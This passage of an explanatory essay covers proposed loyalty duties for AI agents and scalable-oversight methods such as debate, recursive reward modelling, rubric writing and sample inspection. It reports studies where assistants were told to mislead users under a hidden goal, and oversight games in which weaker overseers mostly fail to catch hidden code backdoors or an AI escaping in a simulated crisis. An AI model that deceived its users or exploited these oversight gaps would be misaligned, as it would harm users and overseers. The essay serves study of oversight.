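Greenwood would let companies accept specific duties by contract, which could attract customers who want a loyal agent. But a company that earns a lot from commissions has little reason to volunteer. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, therefore argues that Congress should impose a duty of loyalty. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

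Under their proposal, companies would have four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own or its partners' products against the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

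The duty would apply only while an agent was acting for a user, and at first mainly in areas such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

Disclosure alone would not be enough, because users don't see the options that an agent rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a partner's hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. They doubt that private lawsuits would help, since the user may never find out and would have lost too little to sue over. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but a company might not count a slightly overpriced hotel as a serious incident.

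Automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, already operate under fiduciary or similar rules. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe audits from around 2018 to 2020 which found that two services could put the same client in the same risk category and still recommend substantially different portfolios. Many services also earned money from their own funds, or by holding clients' spare cash at below-market interest rates. US regulators proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the algorithms themselves but withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected. A legal duty gives regulators something to enforce, but the company can still control the details that determine whether a client does well.

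US Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would require large online platforms to let a user's chosen agent act for them "on the same terms as a user". It would also require agent providers to register with the FTC and forbid their agents from benefiting at the user's expense.

Warner released the draft on 29 June 2026. In July the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) referred to it by a bill number, which suggests that he had introduced it. In August Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft and considered its future in the Senate uncertain.

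The bill would stop a platform from blocking an agent merely because it competes with the platform's own. However, an agent with the same access as its user would see only what the user sees. It could submit a complaint or change a setting, but it could not demand the evidence that Legal Aid of Arkansas obtained by going to court.

### Judging the adviser

An adviser from the same company as the assistant it watches may serve that company's interests. Google made both models in the experiment with 120 people, and the adviser still helped, but the researchers had told only the assistant to pursue a hidden goal. The result doesn't show what would happen if the company controlled both models and profited from the bad decision. Even without a conflict of interest, if both models are wrong about the same point of tenancy law, the adviser won't flag the error, and the tenant may take its silence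 as approval.

Users can reduce the first risk by choosing an adviser from a different company. In the simulations, advisers from several companies worked against misleading models made by others. One of the two advisers that best balanced stopping bad decisions with allowing good ones was a very small Google model. People can run it on their own computers, which would also help protect their privacy. But models from different companies may still make the same errors, since the companies may train them on much of the same text. Testers could plant errors to see which ones get past both models.

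Few public descriptions of AI agents yet include independent checks. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers and other documents, chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only four clearly showed an independent check on the result, and one showed a way for people to challenge the agent's actions. Companies may have other controls that they don't publish, but users can't rely on these without knowing about them.

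Users who cannot judge an assistant may be no better at judging an adviser that helps them oversee it. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated their trust in their adviser at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although its false alarms had probably kept some of them from making a good decision. More explanation may not help, because studies of robo-advisers found that it sometimes increased clients' trust without improving their understanding.

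However, users do not have to judge every piece of advice themselves. Testers could publish how often each adviser catches a misleading assistant and how often it raises a false alarm. The rating service planned by Consumer Reports and Stanford could do this. The independent bodies in Warner's draft could too. According to CyberScoop, the FTC would certify these bodies to vet agent providers. The FTC could remove a provider from its register but could not stop platforms from dealing with that provider.

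Users would then need to know only which rating to trust, much as they rely on a safety mark when buying an electrical appliance. For the rating to deserve that trust, providers should not choose and pay the testers themselves, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

Even a loyal and well-tested agent can do only what the technical rules allow. Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later handed to the Agentic AI Foundation. The standard affects which tools an agent can use and what data it can pass on. Gamba and colleagues point out that the foundation's governing board consists of companies such as Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users and consumer groups have no formal standing there, and people harmed by a technical decision cannot appeal it.

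Ad blockers show how a platform can limit software that acts for the user. Google still allowed them in Chrome, but it changed what browser extensions could do, which limited how well they could block ads. Google said the change improved security and speed. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older rules, so people who wanted its full protection had to switch browsers.

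Anyone can read the protocol, propose changes, comment on other people's proposals and run their own software with it, so defenders of the current arrangement can argue that it is unusually open. But the companies on the board control the budget and the membership rules, and most people use agents that run on a provider's computers, where the provider decides which services the agent can reach. Gamba and colleagues want user representatives to have formal standing and a procedure for challenging decisions that harm users. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, offers a precedent for putting users first, as it directs that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict.

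Users can sometimes get good service without formal standing. Large email providers took over spam filtering from volunteer groups that had argued about their criteria in public, and inboxes became much cleaner. But users and email providers both wanted less spam, while a shopper shares fewer interests with a company that earns commission on the sale.

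## Where a representative could fit in scalable oversight

An AI adviser that checks a model can help only after a company has trained and released that model. But training depends on many judgements about what counts as a good answer, and a representative of future users could make some of them. The main proposals for scalable oversight need people at several points but mostly don't specify who they should be.

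| Place | What the representative would see | What it would decide | Where the decision would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of a debate | Two AI systems' arguments about an answer | Which side is right | Into training as a reward, or to the user as a verdict |
| Source of smaller judgements | One part of a larger task, with AI help | Whether that part is good, and how the parts fit together | Into training, often through a model that imitates the judgements |
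| Writer of the standard | Draft rules and sample outputs | What a good output needs, and which errors matter most | To the people or AI systems that score outputs |
| Inspector | A random sample of finished outputs | Which ones are faulty | To the developer, who may correct the model or contact the people affected |

### Judging a debate

Elasky and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as a reward label in training. The model learns to produce more of the answers that judges accept, so if a judge accepts a wrong answer, the model is trained to repeat the error.

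No representative could judge every answer a model gives in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore relies on simulated judges, AI models that imitate human judges. A patients' representative, for example, would judge some debates, and a simulated judge would judge the rest in the same way. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones will not, such as a tendency to believe whichever side makes the more emotional appeal.

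A judge may need to look at very little of each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step against its two inputs. For a calculation with m simple steps, the judge reads at most

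log₂(m) + 3

bits of information. For a million steps that is about 23 bits, 20 of which only identify the step Bob chose. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never errs. It also leaves open how many judgements debate needs when some steps are questions about human values.

Arguments that rest on less exact judgements need more checking. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice argues that most published papers support a claim, and says two-thirds do. If most papers do not support it, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts in her favour. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of her supporting papers at random. But if Alice claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion,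 and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's rules, Alice loses if her case is that fragile.

Each paper may need its own argument, so a debate can go several levels deep before it reaches a question a person can judge. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, one run of the debate exposes a false claim one time in 64. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of exposing it. That is far fewer than the roughly 970,000 questions at the lowest level if every claim splits into 99 parts, but it is still a lot of work for one disputed answer. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses only human judgements and no knowledge of how people reach them.

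The rule against fragile arguments suits a review of research better than a benefits decision. In Arkansas, a score of 3 rather than 4 on one item could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month, so even an honest argument could depend on a single judgement.

A representative could also mediate. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems look for the exact point on which they disagree and may revise their positions. The judge then checks their shared answer or settles any remaining disagreement. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. However, the method assumes that both systems reason honestly, and a weak judge will usually accept an answer both systems agree on, even if it is wrong.

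### Mistakes that judges share

Debate can tolerate some systematic error if it is rare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting one debater, Bob, replace the human answers to up to that share of questions. The other debater, Alice, could then win only if her argument still held with those answers replaced.

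This protection depends on which questions people have to answer. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and all the errors concern a topic that makes up 2% of those questions. If the debaters learn to steer every dispute towards that topic, the judge will be wrong half the time. A commenter on the post asked how to measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of a larger, more expert team, which is possible for some questions.

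A judge who has worked with tenants might avoid mistakes that a typical rater would make about tenancy disputes. But experience can also strengthen a mistaken belief. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method. It recommends testing whether such methods resist confirmation bias and whether they work better than deferring to the model.

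Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single AI judge did better than the whole panel, because majority voting diluted its answers with weaker, overlapping votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions that treated AI jurors as independent were typically wrong about a jury's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation cut the error to less than one point. Human jurors' errors may overlap less, but a panel drawn from one profession or organisation could have the same problem.

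### Answering the smaller questions

If nobody can judge a whole task, people may still be able to judge its parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a way to train a model on this basis:

1. A person takes a hard question and asks several easier ones that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
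3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give such answers directly, and the person uses the improved model on harder questions.

A second model learns to predict which questions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers, and it soon takes over most of these steps. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way.

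Recursive reward modelling uses a similar idea to help people score a model's work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe how people first train a model on a task they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge a more capable model, which can later help with an even harder task. To train a model that writes research papers, for example, they could use helper models to check whether the experiments were sound and the writing clear. The people's scores train a reward model, which then scores the new model's work.

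A tenants' representative could score legal advice in this way, while helpers checked the cited law and looked for missed deadlines. The representative might also notice that nobody was checking whether tenants could afford to follow the advice. Such gaps matter because, as Leike and colleagues warn, the new model may sacrifice anything the scores leave out.

These methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that some parts will still be hard to judge and experts may disagree about them. Dividing the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues expect better training for judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion to help, but probably not enough.

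They also see a problem in putting the parts back together. Suppose three helpers each miss a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if their only errors come from the same incomplete medical record, all three miss it 20% of the time. In the second case, a representative who treats their reports as independent evidence will be far too confident.

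Bowkis and colleagues write about research into whether advanced AI is safe, where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. Mistakes in ordinary advice are usually less dangerous. Some come to light later, such as a court date the chatbot got wrong, but others never do because the client can't tell what better advice would have achieved.

### As AI systems pull ahead

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors would grow as each model helps to train the next. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. More stages can still be worthwhile, because each overseer is then closer in ability to the model it oversees.

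In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this trade-off by having AI models play four games in which a weaker overseer faces stronger opponents. They measured the models' general ability with chess-style ratings. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead would win about 91% of games. The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success against opponents rated 400 points higher, using the best number of stages for each game.

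| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. On the main set of debate questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage, so giving a representative better AI help could be worthwhile. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

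The overseers in these games were AI models, and the researchers had instructed the opponents to deceive the overseers, so the percentages don't predict how well human representatives would do. They do suggest that how well a representative does will depend heavily on the task, and that a method that works with today's systems may fail with stronger ones.

### Writing the standard

A representative could have more influence by writing the standard that others use to score outputs. For a chatbot that advises tenants, the standard might require every answer about an eviction claim to give the deadline for a reply. It might also penalize leaving out the deadline much more than writing too long an answer. AI graders could then apply the standard to thousands of outputs in training, and the model would learn from their scores.

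This needs far fewer human judgements than scoring each output. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that reviewers who can't judge every change to an AI-written program can still judge the decisions and requirements the program has to satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer.

But the graders may misapply the standard, and checking one against another may not reveal it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an AI grader called Jev confidently disagreed with the reference answers. The middle verdict of three language models matched Jev's in 82 of them. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, which would produce the same pattern. To find out, the representative would have to score some outputs personally and investigate the disagreements.

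A standard can also fail when graders follow it perfectly. New York City's formula for bias audits, for example, can miss a large gap between the men and women who get interviews. A representative who writes the standard should therefore also look at finished outputs.

### Inspecting a sample

An inspector reads a random selection of outputs and reports the faulty ones to the developer. If a share f of outputs are faulty, and the inspector recognises a share r of the faults, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n outputs is

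1 − (1 − f × r)ⁿ.

Suppose 0.5% of outputs are faulty and the inspector recognises half of the faults. A sample of 20 outputs gives about a 5% chance of finding at least one fault, a sample of 500 gives about 71%, and a sample of about 1,200 gives 95%.

The formula assumes that each output is equally likely to be faulty, whether or not the others are. It can be badly wrong if faults cluster. If they all occur in conversations in one language, for example, an inspector who samples only other languages will find none.

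The formula can also hide a type of fault that the inspector never recognises. Suppose half the faults are wrong dates and half are missing treatment options. The table compares an inspector who recognises half of each type with one who recognises every wrong date but no missing options.

| Outputs inspected | Chance of finding any fault, either inspector | Chance of finding a missing option, first inspector | Chance of finding a missing option, second inspector |
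|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0% |

If the developer then corrects the dates, the second inspector will find nothing wrong in later samples, although one output in 400 still leaves out a treatment. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval tends to produce this situation, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Planting faults of each type in the sample would show which ones the inspector misses, but only for types somebody has thought of.

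Reading more outputs can make inspection worse. An inspector who read 2,000 outputs and became so tired that they recognised only 10% of faults would have a 63% chance of finding one, which is lower than a rested inspector's chance with 500 outputs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reviewers who approve AI agents' actions, but it uses a model that assumes people tire as their workload grows and did not measure real reviewers.

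Some outputs are too long to check in full. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser whose AI system claims a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of its J requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against the records. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing it. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough have passed. The user gets the decision directly, without any retraining.

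Each extra check makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. In the following example, a correctly performed check exposes a false claim at least a quarter of the time, and the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks.

| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 90% |
| 10 | 7% | 82% |
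| 20 | 0.5% | 67% |

The last column assumes that the AI system always answers the reviewer's questions adequately. Zhang and colleagues took such error rates as given and used AI models as reviewers in their simulations, so they did not measure how reliable human reviewers are.

### What is true and whose interests count

People who agree on the facts may still want different decisions. Suppose an insurer and a patient agree that there is a 30% chance that an injection is medically justified. If p is that chance, H is the harm of wrongly refusing it and C is the cost of wrongly approving it, approval is the better choice when

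p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If p is 30% and the two mistakes are equally bad, the insurer should refuse, because approval is better only when p is above 50%. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong approval, the insurer should approve, because the threshold drops to about 17%. A debate might help establish the 30%, but it can't settle whose view of the harm should count.

The protocols mainly address the factual question. Zhang and colleagues cover only statements that are definitely true or false. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, assumes that someone could in principle know how good each output is. Leike and colleagues consider one system serving one user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences it should follow and how to weigh them against other people's.

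Christiano and colleagues note that combining the answers to smaller questions usually involves "both facts and value judgments". A model that learns to imitate a rater doing this will pick up the rater's priorities as well as their knowledge. Developers who choose all the raters therefore decide whose priorities the model learns.

Pooling raters' answers can reduce random mistakes, but it can also override a minority with different needs. If 70 raters prefer brief medical advice and 30 want every option explained, a majority vote treats the 30 as wrong, even though they may be the people with complicated conditions. A panel of AI judges is a poor substitute for these raters, because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that shared errors severely limited how well panels captured human disagreement.

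UK AISI calls representative democracy a special case of weak-to-strong alignment, in which less capable supervisors guide a more capable system. Voters supervise officials who know more than they do, but elections also give people with different interests a say in who governs. Most people who rely on an AI system have no say in who rates its answers. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that human authority should not shrink as AI becomes more capable, because an agent that predicts a decision's consequences better than any engineer may still have no right to make that decision.

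An advocate is therefore better suited to writing standards than to judging factual disputes. A tenants' advocate can properly argue that missed deadlines should count heavily against a chatbot. But if the same advocate judged debates about tenancy law and favoured tenants, the model could learn the law wrongly and give tenants bad advice. Impartial judges and inspectors should decide the facts. The developer should not be free to choose and pay them, for the same reason that polluting plants in Gujarat should not choose their auditors.

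Even a standard written by advocates can leave people out. One written only for people like the Arkansas plaintiffs might have protected existing hours of care without addressing how long new applicants had to wait.
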